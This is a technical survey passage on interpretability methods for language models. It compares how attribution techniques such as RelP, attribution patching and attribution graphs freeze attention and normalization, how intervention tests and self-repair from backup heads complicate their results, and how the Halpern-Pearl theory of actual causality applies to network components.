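| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | treat the denominator as a constant | frozen normalization scale |
| Attention | treat the attention weights as constants | frozen attention pattern |
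| GELU, SiLU | write the function as $z\cdot g(z)$ and treat $g(z)$ as a constant | He and colleagues' approximation for MLPs |
| Product of two activations in a gated MLP | give each factor half of the relevance | none |

The normalization rule, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, is freezing under another name, down to the stop-gradient in the code.

In the earlier example, where a model multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, the half rule gives 6 to each factor. The shares add up to 12, but removing either factor would reduce the output by 12, so neither share equals the effect of removal.

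The methods handle attention differently. Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights constant. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) passes relevance to the values and, through the softmax, to the queries and keys. Jafari and colleagues list the constant-weights rule, but their experiments instead use an ordinary gradient through the softmax. Later work under the name RelP does freeze attention, so comparing results requires checking which version produced them.

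RelP is attribution patching with these rules in the backward pass, and it takes no more compute. Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, where the second prompt of each pair swaps the names. They measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the results of activation patching. Each cell gives the correlation for plain attribution patching first, then for RelP.

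| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception is attention in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. The weakest results come from Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the high correlations in small models may not carry over to the models people most want to explain. Correlation also ignores overall size, so estimates that were all double the true values would still have a correlation of 1.

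### Which nonlinearity causes the errors

Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching for language models, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for the method. Baroni and colleagues tested this on their version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, where DLA became exact. They used 480 John-and-Mary prompts and patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do badly.

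For each layer, they compared the total error with that of the ordinary fine-tuned control. A positive score would have meant that removing LayerNorm helped. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement, which surprised them.

DLA measures only the direct path, but a patch to the residual stream also passes through all the later MLPs and softmaxes. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from nonlinearities like these.

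If the normalization contributes little error, as their result suggests, the GELU rule probably accounts for most of RelP's improvement in the GPT-2 models, where Jafari and colleagues changed the gradient only at the normalization and the GELU. The rule plausibly helps because holding $g(z)$ constant predicts the exact change in a neuron's output when its input falls to zero, while the slope is reliable only for small changes. The inference isn't secure, because the two studies measured errors differently, and a model that has learned to work without LayerNorm may rely more on its other nonlinearities.

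### Circuits made of neurons

With rules like these, an analyst can use the model's own neurons as the nodes of a graph, without training a transcoder or adding error nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They froze the normalization scales, the attention patterns and the gating part of the SiLU, and applied the half rule. They prove that total attribution is then the same at every layer.

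Their main test used sentences such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". Keeping about 200 neurons and setting all the others to their average activations preserved nearly all the model's preference for the right verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. In almost every setting, these rules gave better circuits than integrated gradients, with one backward pass instead of ten.

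Arora and colleagues ran these tests on the original model, where attention could change in response, so the tests are a fair check on the choice of neurons. But they left all the attention heads working, which means the tests can't show whether the graph misses causes that act through queries and keys.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026), from the same team, builds such a graph, then automatically groups neurons that have similar inputs and effects and uses language models to describe each group. It stops all gradients at the queries and keys, and leaves query-key attribution for neurons to future work.

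The groups affect the output. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Another prompt sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. Incoherent answers also rose from 5% to 21%, so the intervention did some general damage.

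### Credit through keys and queries without gradients

*Every Component Is a Lookup*, from May 2026, credits components for attracting attention without using gradients or training a replacement model. It starts from each component's share of the logit and works backward. It passes a head's credit to the positions the head attended to, and then to the earlier components that wrote to each position, in proportion to how much each one added to the attention score. Saturation doesn't shrink this credit because the method divides up scores instead of using the slope of the softmax.

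The basic version follows only the keys, so it credits whatever attracted the head's attention and not whatever supplied the copied content. Freezing makes the opposite mistake. A fuller version splits the credit equally among keys, queries and values. On 100 John-and-Mary prompts in GPT-2 small, the best key-only variant gave the correct name the most credit of any token on 21% of prompts, compared with 97% for the best full variant.

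A method that follows values can easily pass that test, since the model copies the name from the prompt. The repeated name is a harder test, because in GPT-2 small the second mention of "John" triggers heads that suppress "John" as an answer. When the full variant traced support for the repeated name, it gave the first mention 22.2% of the credit and the second 7.3%. In control prompts with no repetition, the name in the second mention's place got 23.9% of the credit for its own logit. The method therefore picks up the suppression, which a method that only follows copying would miss.

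The equal thirds are a convention, though, and don't depend on what happened on the prompt. The method still holds the normalization scales fixed. All the tests use a single task, and the computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Matching the method to the purpose

If the shares have to add up to the total, the analyst has to freeze something or use a convention to divide products among their factors, and should trace the queries and keys separately. QK attribution does this tracing for individual heads. If the aim is only to find important components, the shares don't need to add up, and AtP\* or RelP followed by activation patching of the top candidates is a better choice. Plain attribution patching is a poor way to judge queries and keys, since AtP\*'s correction takes little extra compute.

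| Method | Held fixed | Do shares add up? | Main blind spots | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | attention patterns, normalization scales, transcoder errors | yes | causes that act through the fixed quantities | a trained transcoder, then one backward pass per target |
| Attribution patching | nothing | no | saturated attention, effects that nearly cancel | two forward passes and one backward pass |
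| AtP\* (Kramár and colleagues) | nothing | no | nonlinearities after the softmax, the sign of an effect | under two further forward passes, and up to one backward pass per layer |
| RelP as Jafari and colleagues tested it | normalization scales, activation gates | no | saturated attention, changes of scale | same as attribution patching |
| RelP with frozen attention (Arora and colleagues) | normalization scales, activation gates, attention patterns | yes | causes that act through queries, keys or the scale | one backward pass to score all neurons |
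| *Every Component Is a Lookup*, full version | normalization scales | approximately | changes of scale, the size of a removal's effect | one forward pass, then a calculation that grows with the square of the number of layers |
| Activation patching | nothing | no | components whose loss later layers make up for | one run per component |

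## Testing a frozen attribution by intervention

Experiments can test an attribution graph's predictions. If the graph for the "DAG" acronym is right, for example, suppressing the features for the word "Digital" should weaken the features that promote a D and lower the logit of "DAG". How much a successful test shows depends on which parts of the model the experimenter allows to change in response.

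### The basic test

To test a claim from a graph:

1. Choose a feature, or a group of features with the same role. Use the graph to predict which later features and logits will change, in which direction, and which will stay about the same.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, but change what the feature writes. If its activation is $a$ and its decoder vector is $d$, multiplying the activation by $M$ adds $(M-1)\,a\,d$ to the MLP's output. Setting $M=0$ removes the feature.
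3. Recompute the later layers. Apply the transcoder to the new MLP inputs to get the later features' new activations, and record the new logits.
4. Compare the changes with the predictions.

Step 2 has to use the original model. The graph describes the local replacement model. *DifFRACT* points out that an intervention in that model therefore agrees with the graph by definition and shows only that the graph is internally consistent.

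Predictions that something will not change are also worth testing. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path to "basketball" from the player's name and another from the word "sport". Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either group of features strongly lowered the "basketball" logit but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected for parallel paths.

### Constrained and iterative patching

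Step 2 is harder with a cross-layer transcoder because one feature writes to many layers, so subtracting its output at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature accounts for an output of 1 in layer 2 and another 1 in layer 3, but the model's actual layer 3 writes its 1 only because it reads the 1 from layer 2. Subtracting 1 in layer 2 already brings both outputs to 0. Subtracting another 1 in layer 3 brings that layer's output to −1, so the total changes by 3 instead of 2.

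Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, use the original run to calculate what each MLP in the range would output with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. The layers after the range run normally. In the example, holding both outputs at 0 gives the correct total change of 2.

The drawback is that the intervention can't have knock-on effects inside the range. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 may respond, but the fixed MLP outputs overwrite most or all of the effects of its response. A longer range includes more of what the feature being intervened on writes, but it tests less of how the model responds, and a range covering every layer would test nothing because all the MLP outputs would be fixed.

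The experimenter can also use this trade-off to check where in the model a feature has its effect. On the acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and later. The effect on the "DAG" logit should therefore level off as the end of the range approaches layer 13 and then shrink as the range starts to cover the intermediate features.

Iterative patching allows knock-on effects inside the range. After each change, it recomputes the features that read from the affected layers and passes their new values on. But these values come from the transcoder rather than the real MLPs, so within the range the method relies on the replacement it is supposed to test. Errors also build up with each round of encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching the better way to check the edges of a graph.

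### Why direct edges almost always pass

In these experiments, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns at their original values, as in the graph, which makes direct edges very easy to confirm. If the patched range ends at the target's layer, the source's output passes through the same fixed matrices that define the edge, so the result is guaranteed apart from any change in the normalization scale. For other ranges, they describe direct edges as "nearly forced to be confirmed".

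Suppose that, according to a graph, feature A activates feature B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a token. Suppressing A will weaken B almost regardless of how the model works. The changes in C and in the logit are informative because they depend on whether the real MLPs respond to B as the transcoder does. On the acronym prompt, suppressing either the "Digital" features or the "Analytics" features weakened the features that promote "DA", which are later in the chain.

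For the same reason, the test can't reveal that the graph has missed an effect that runs through attention. The graph predicts no effect, and the experiment shows none.

### How well the predictions hold

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs quantitatively in three ways. For a sample of 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. A feature's influence on the logits, which counts paths of every length, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the logit did, so following indirect paths adds information. Both measures predicted the change better than the feature's activation alone.

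They also looked at pairs of features, again averaging over 20 prompts. They removed the earlier feature by constrained patching, from its own layer to two layers later, and recorded the relative change in the later feature's activation. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank the pairs identically. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse.

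I think 0.72 is good evidence that the graph finds many of the right connections, but weaker evidence that it gets the sizes of the effects right. A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, and both measures ignore sign, so a feature that the graph wrongly shows as helpful could still count as a success. The pairs also presumably include many whose direct edge was almost certain to pass. *DifFRACT* ran a similar test on its image generator, using the top 30 features for each target, and concluded that its graphs were about as faithful as the language model's.

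The third test is stricter because it compares the whole internal state of the two models. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, at a single token position. They added random directions, added the directions that features read, or changed an earlier feature, then compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, these changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4 between the two models. In a more detailed breakdown for the largest dictionary, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8.

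These two figures suggest that one layer later, the replacement model gets the size of the change about right. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.8 differ by a squared error of at least 0.36 (1 minus 0.8 squared) even after the best rescaling, so little of the 0.4 error can come from a mistake in size. Over further layers, the direction gets gradually worse, while the size becomes badly wrong, more so for larger dictionaries.

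Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization scales cause the errors in size. When an intervention lengthens the residual stream vector in the original model, the next normalization divides by a larger scale and partly undoes the growth. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old scale, so the growth carries over into the next layer, where it can build up further. They did not test this explanation, but one could do so by freezing the scales in the original model too and checking whether the sizes then agree.

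This comparison used frozen attention patterns in both models. The results therefore show how well transcoders and fixed scales approximate the real MLPs and normalizations, but not what happens when an intervention changes where a head attends. The agreement would probably be worse if attention patterns could change in the original model.

### Why features needed negative values

Removing a feature often wasn't enough to change the model's output, so Ameisen and colleagues had to set many features to negative multiples of their original activations. In the acronym experiments they usually multiplied by −1, which changes the residual stream twice as much as removal. The group that promotes an A in the second position contained only one feature and had a minor effect at −1. It had a visible effect at −5, a change six times as large as removal.

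The authors suspect that the features play the expected role but capture only part of the mechanism. Other features or the error nodes may account for the rest. Such an experiment can show that a direction in the residual stream affects the output as the graph indicates, but not how much the original output depended on the feature. The values used in the experiment may also never occur when the model processes real text.

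Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and usually reported the one with the largest effect. Reporting the largest effect is reasonable when testing whether an effect exists, but it exaggerates the typical size. To measure a feature's contribution, the experimenter should remove the feature once, over a range chosen in advance.

### When later layers compensate

A component's large attribution can be correct even when removing the component barely changes the output, because other parts of the model may compensate. Researchers first saw this with the backup heads of GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout during training caused it.

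In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the general explanation by finding the same behavior in a model trained without dropout. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token. The later layers' response was also quite regular. When attention layer 23 of 32 was removed, the size of its lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response. Most of that response came from MLPs that stopped lowering the predicted token's logit. Other attention layers played a larger part when earlier layers were removed.

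A small total effect can therefore have two very different explanations. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2:

- **Erasure.** As with L0H2 in GELU-4L, later components were cancelling 1.8 of the head's 2. Its net contribution was only 0.2, so a credit of 2 is misleading.
- **Backup.** A later component was writing nothing and starts writing 1.8 when the head is gone. On the original prompt, the logit did depend on the head's 2, so the credit is fair.

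One can tell erasure from backup by comparing the later components' shares before and after the removal. A share that rises from a negative value towards zero indicates erasure, and one that rises from zero indicates a backup.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution to it. If a head's direct contribution of 0.5 is removed but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Across tokens, self-repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's original contribution, so an average over many texts is a poor estimate for one prompt.

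They traced part of it to erasure by individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the single most responsive neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's share in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so freezing a fixed list of neurons can't remove the problem.

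Another part of self-repair comes from the final LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda froze the outputs of everything after the removed head and let only the normalization scale change, and much of the lost logit still came back. A small change in scale can cause this. If the logit is 15 and the original scale is 1.02 times the new one, removing a head whose direct contribution is 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.21. The paper's 30% estimate for LayerNorm is a fraction of the head's direct contribution, although one passage describes it as a fraction of all self-repair.

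Because this repair is partly a side effect of the intervention, Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm, or at least not replacing outputs with zeros, since zeros change the length of the stream the most. An output from an unrelated text is a better replacement, but it is noisy. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

Changes in attention patterns can also compensate for an intervention, which would explain why Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads in the "Aunt Sally" example once they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. An intervention on a few heads can therefore fail when attention patterns aren't frozen, even if those heads do what the explanation claims. The finding comes from one prompt, and the researchers counted heads instead of measuring how much of the lost effect the other heads restored.

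### Finding backup heads by removing two things at once

Backup heads are hard to find by removing one head at a time, because a backup does little until the main heads are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, measures the effect of removing each head, first from the intact model and then from the model with a chosen set of main heads already removed. It ranks the heads by how much their effect grew.

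The paper tested this on John-and-Mary prompts in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three main name-copying heads and eight backup heads. The table shows how much each group contributed to the right name's lead over the wrong one. MLPs and other terms account for the small remainder.

| | Intact model | Main heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
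| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Right name's lead over the wrong one | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The three main heads' shares make up nearly the whole lead, but their total effect is small. The known backup heads account for only about half of the compensation, and other heads account for the rest. Some of the compensation from these other heads may be reduced erasure, since their combined contribution counted against the right name in the intact model.

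To check that the backups do some of the repair, the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups' outputs at their original values. The lead fell by a further 0.57. This is less than the 1.11 in the table, perhaps because other components compensated in turn. The shares after removal also use the new normalization scale, so part of the 1.11 may be growth from rescaling, which still occurs when the backups' outputs are held fixed.

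Ranking heads by growth separated the backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the intact model, removing single heads scored 0.603 and the best gradient method scored 0.665. The result depends on which heads are removed. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Removing those sets instead of the main heads gave a score of about 0.40.

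As mentioned in the discussion of DLA, freezing the LayerNorm denominators raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983. The known backups kept most of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. So normalization made unrelated heads look more like backups than they were, but it did not create the backups. This control leaves attention patterns free, so it doesn't show how much of the backups' response comes from attending to different words and how much from copying different content.

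Running the gradient method AtP\* in both states and taking the difference scored 0.938, almost as good as removing every head. Comparing the two states therefore matters more than how importance is measured. But even the full method ranked only four of the eight known backups in its top eight. In a broader test on four kinds of mechanism, growth and measured repair agreed in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method is useful for proposing candidates, which need their own tests.

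### Running each intervention four times

A single experiment can't show whether a disagreement with the graph comes from the normalization scales, the attention patterns or the transcoder. Four runs of the original model can, if they differ only in what the experimenter freezes:

1. Save the attention patterns and all the normalization scales from a normal run. Replay them without any intervention, and check that the logits stay the same.
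2. Make the intervention in the local replacement model and record the change in the target. This is the graph's prediction, and it allows for features that cross their thresholds.
3. Make the same intervention in the original model with attention patterns and scales frozen. The real MLPs respond in this run and in all the others.
4. Repeat it with only the scales free.
5. Repeat it with only the attention patterns free, computing queries and keys with the saved scales.
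6. Repeat it with both free. This gives the total effect.

Write $E$ for the fall in the target in each run. The contributions are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{transcoder error} &= E_{\text{frozen}} - E_{\text{graph}}\\
\text{scales} &= E_{\text{scales free}} - E_{\text{frozen}}\\
\text{attention} &= E_{\text{attention free}} - E_{\text{frozen}}\\
\text{interaction} &= E_{\text{all free}} - E_{\text{scales free}} - E_{\text{attention free}} + E_{\text{frozen}}
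\end{aligned}$$

These four numbers and the graph's prediction add up exactly to the total effect. The interaction term is needed because scales and attention affect each other. For example, a component that lengthens the residual stream at a head's query position spreads that head's attention, but only when both the scales and the attention patterns are free to change.

The table shows three invented features and the fall in a logit after removing each one.

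| Feature | Graph | All frozen | Only scales free | Only attention free | All free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a fact that the text repeats | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Acts through a head's keys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Lengthens the stream | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

For the repeated fact, the total effect is a fifth of the graph's prediction. The transcoder accounts for −0.3 of the difference, the scales for −0.4 and attention for −1.1, with an interaction of +0.2. Most of the difference therefore comes from heads that attend elsewhere once the feature is removed, probably to the other statement of the fact. The graph's account of the original prompt may still be largely right.

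The graph misses the effect of the feature that acts through keys. The runs suggest that this effect passes through attention, which could be examined with QK attribution, for instance. The effect of the feature that lengthens the residual stream reverses sign once the normalization scales can change, much as an entropy neuron's effect on confidence appears only when they can change. A test that unfroze only attention would have missed the sign reversal and seemed to confirm the graph.

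The intervention has to be the same in all the runs, including the replacement value and the range of layers. It should remove the feature rather than push it to a negative multiple of its activation, because the test compares effect sizes. Repeating the whole set of runs with several replacement values, and with a few random features of similar activation, shows how large a difference has to be to be meaningful.

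For DLA, comparing a component's share, direct effect and total effect serves the same purpose.

If removing a feature has a large effect with attention and scales frozen but almost none with both free, the next step is to find what compensated. An experimenter can compare the later components' shares in the two runs, then remove the feature again while holding the components that changed most at their original outputs. If the effect returns, those components were compensating, and their shares in the intact run show whether they had been erasing the feature's output or were inactive backups.

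## Deciding what causal claim a frozen attribution supports

Removing a feature can have a large effect when attention patterns and scales are frozen, but almost none when they are allowed to change. Both measurements are correct, so whether the feature caused the output depends on what "caused" means. McGrath and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed a layer and later layers compensated for it. They asked whether the layer that acted in the intact model or the circuits that compensate for its loss should be considered responsible, and suggested that the theory of actual causality might help. That theory deals with the causes of single events, such as one answer to one prompt, rather than general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

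### The frozen share as a controlled direct effect

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, gives the formula for a controlled direct effect. It is the change in an outcome $Y$ when a cause changes from $x^*$ to $x$ while everything else that feeds directly into the outcome stays at fixed values $z$:

$$\mathrm{CDE}_z = Y(x, z) - Y(x^*, z)$$

A DLA share has this form. The cause is a component's output, $x$ is its value on the prompt, and $x^*$ is zero. The values held fixed, $z$, are the other components' outputs and the final normalization scale, all taken from the prompt. An edge of an attribution graph has the same form, with a later feature's input as the outcome. When a contribution is summed over all paths through the graph, fewer values are held fixed, because the features in between can respond.

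The choice of $z$ can change the measured effect in a nonlinear system, but not in a linear one. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no effect if we hold aspirin at zero, but it works if we hold aspirin at a normal dose. Similarly, the effect of a value vector depends on where we hold the attention weight. In the earlier two-position head, a value of 1 at position A contributes 0.88 with the weight from the prompt, but only 0.50 with the weight from the run without the key feature.

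Frozen attributions always use the values from the prompt. Pearl calls an effect computed with such naturally occurring values a natural direct effect, and describes the question it is used to answer as attributional. This effect is a number, so we need a separate definition of causation to decide, yes or no, whether the component caused the model to answer "Sally".

### Actual causes and their witnesses

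The usual legal test for causation is whether the event would have happened but for the supposed cause. It fails in a well-known example where Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the test wrongly rules out her throw as the cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, deals with this by letting us hold some facts fixed. $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions are met:

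1. $X$ really had the value $x$, and $\varphi$ really happened.
2. There is another value $x'$ and a set $W$ of other variables such that $\varphi$ fails when $X$ is set to $x'$ and $W$ keeps its actual values $w$. In symbols, $[X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
3. If $X$ consists of several variables, no smaller group of them meets the first two conditions.

The witness consists of the held variables, their values and $x'$. For Suzy, the witness holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the bottle survives if she doesn't throw. No witness exists for Billy, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does. Earlier versions of the definition also let $W$ take values that never occurred, which produced some strange causes and made causes harder to compute. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, from August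 2026, adopts the 2015 version for both reasons.

Freezing attention patterns and normalization scales is one particular choice of $W$. This has different consequences for flips, nonzero shares and zero shares.

**A changed outcome under freezing is evidence of an actual cause.** The analyst first has to define an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as "the most likely next token is 'Sally'". If removing one component changes that token while attention patterns and normalization scales keep their values from the prompt, the component is an actual cause. For a group of features, the analyst must also check that removing only some of them wouldn't change the outcome. As with other interventions, the test has to use the original model.

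DLA can show whether removing a component flips the prediction without a further run. The prediction flips if the component's contribution to the top token's lead over some other token is larger than that lead. Freezing the final scale rarely changes this result, because any scale divides all the logits by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged. Only a bias added after the division can make a difference. In GPT-2 small, such a bias favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1, so the scale could change which of the two ranks higher when their logits are close. Otherwise, errors from the frozen scale affect claims about probabilities and effect sizes, but not claims about which token is predicted.

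**A nonzero share does not make a component a cause.** Halpern describes two companies whose pollution kills the fish in a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60, so B's share is 37.5% whatever amount is lethal. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, because its 100 kilograms are enough without B. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. Likewise, when "Mary" leads "John" by 3.3 logits, removing a head that supplies 0.5 of that 3.3 can still leave "Mary" ahead. Halpern suggests using a separate measure for contributors like B, a degree of responsibility or blame.

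**A zero share shows only that holding this particular set of variables reveals no causal effect.** Holding a different set, or none at all, may reveal one. Halpern proves that anything that passes the ordinary but-for test, which holds nothing fixed, is an actual cause. Ruling out a component as a cause would require trying every possible set $W$ of held variables. He shows that deciding whether even a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. In GPT-2 small, there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ ways to choose which of the 144 heads' patterns to hold, even before counting other variables.

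### When freezing gives the better verdict, and when the worse

The table applies the definition to four features from the earlier examples of a two-position head. We assume that the model's answer depends on whether the head's output exceeds some threshold.

| What the feature does | Threshold | Output on the prompt | Feature removed, pattern free | Feature removed, pattern frozen | Verdict of the definition |
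|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only attracts attention to A | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 | cause |
| Supplies A's value and attracts attention to A, while B holds the same value | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 | cause |
| Attracts attention to A, as does a second feature that would suffice alone | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | part of a cause |
| Raises A's value but drives attention away from A | 1.2 | 1.50 | 1.91 | 1.00 | cause |

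Plain removal correctly identifies the feature that only attracts attention as a cause. Freezing misses it because the frozen pattern lies on the feature's route to the output. Similarly, if we held fixed that Suzy's rock hits the bottle, her throw would seem to make no difference.

Freezing the attention pattern works better than plain removal when positions A and B hold the same value, a case of preemption like the bottle example. If A is removed without freezing, the head can switch to B, which hides A's causal role. Freezing the pattern prevents that switch.

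Backup heads are another case of preemption. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, which first set out these problems for interpretability researchers, expected simple ablation to find the main component and miss only its backup. But if the backup compensated completely, ablation would miss the main component too, and in GPT-2 small it nearly does. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that ordinary patching gives the main name-copying heads an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When they held various later heads at their original outputs as witnesses and averaged the results, the main heads' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' effect fell to 0.60.

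But holding more heads fixed is not always better. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held every later head that could serve as a witness, their method found worse circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Their evaluation probably explains part of this result, because it let all the other heads respond freely, so a head with a good backup would score poorly even if it was an actual cause.

Whether a backup component can compensate also depends on the kind of attribution. DLA holds every other component's output fixed, so no backup can respond. An attribution graph freezes only attention patterns, normalization scales and error terms, so a backup that responds through later features can still compensate inside the frozen model.

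The two features that could each attract the head's attention alone are a case of overdetermination. Halpern's example is a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist, either of which would have been enough. The two together are a cause of the fire, and each alone is only part of that cause. Freezing the attention pattern gives both features zero credit. Their effect appears only when we remove both and let the pattern change.

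It is unclear how often this happens in trained models. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown such simultaneous causes in a large language model, because contributions usually add up and each has a measurable effect. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the answer's lead and the rest of the model subtracts 2. The lead is 4, and removing either head reduces it to 1. The answer stays the same, but measuring the lead would show each head's effect. True redundancy requires a response that has levelled off, and a saturated softmax is a likely place to find one.

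Mueller argues that puzzles about yes-or-no causes apply to networks even though networks deal in continuous quantities, because two saturated causes both have tiny continuous effects, and because researchers turn effect sizes into yes-or-no verdicts anyway when they discard everything below a cut-off. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) describes the practical result. When several pathways do the same job, pruning has to keep some and drop others, and small differences between inputs can change which ones it keeps. Two pruned circuits can therefore look different although the model computes the same thing.

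The most awkward case is the feature that raises A's value but drives attention away. If we freeze the pattern and remove the feature, the output falls below the threshold, so the feature counts as a cause under the definition. But if the pattern could change, removing the feature would have raised the output. Halpern discusses a story with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote counts as saving the victim's life, but most people would deny that it did.

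Erasure has the same structure. Suppose a token leads by 1, with one head adding 2 to the lead and later heads erasing 1.8 of that, as in the earlier example. Removing the first head changes the lead to −1 if the later heads' output stays fixed. If their output can change, they no longer erase the 1.8, and the token still leads by 0.8. A flip under freezing can therefore come from preemption or erasure, and the analyst has to find out which before calling the component responsible for the answer.

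### Chains of causes

Even if an attribution graph shows that a word activated a feature and the feature produced the answer, Mueller warns against concluding that the word caused the answer. He uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Mueller therefore recommends reading each edge as a local claim, unless all of the earlier node's influence has to pass through the node in between.

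Such local claims are still useful. In an earlier circuit for number sequences in Pythia-70M, a feature that promotes the next item in a list had no inputs, because the method kept only nodes that affected the model's output. Mueller made the feature's activation the target and found a chain leading to it, from features for particular numbers through features for lists of numbers to features for increasing sequences. Attribution graphs routinely use features as targets, so they can provide this kind of explanation. A claim that the start of a chain affects its end needs a separate test, in which the analyst removes the word or the early feature and checks the output.

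### States the model could never reach

If we freeze a head's attention pattern and remove the feature that made the head attend to a word, the head still attends to that word. No prompt could put the model in this state, so we may doubt that studying it shows anything about how the model works.

The worry applies to interventions in general. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common techniques and found that all of them produce internal states outside the natural range. They also built a small network in which such states lead to a false conclusion. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to an input of class B made the network classify it as A. For one of the inputs, the change came entirely from a unit that no natural example of class A activates. When they moved the altered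 state back among natural examples of class A, the network no longer classified it as A.

One reply is that the standard treatment of preemption relies on such states. In Suzy's witness, Billy throws accurately, nothing is in the way, and his rock still doesn't hit. Nobody thinks this could happen. Holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock doesn't hit lets us ask what Suzy's throw did, apart from Billy's. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) develops this idea by defining actual causes as whatever the outcome depends on in a suitably simplified model.

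Another reply is that an impossible state does harm only if some later computation reacts to it. Grant and colleagues themselves call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that the claim is about. In DLA, a frozen final scale produces a normalized vector of the wrong length, but only a linear map follows, so no later nonlinear computation can react to the error. Inside an attention head, the OV circuit copies the same content regardless of how the attention weights were produced. The risk is in the later layers of the original model, where an MLP may respond abnormally to a combination of inputs that never occurs on real text.

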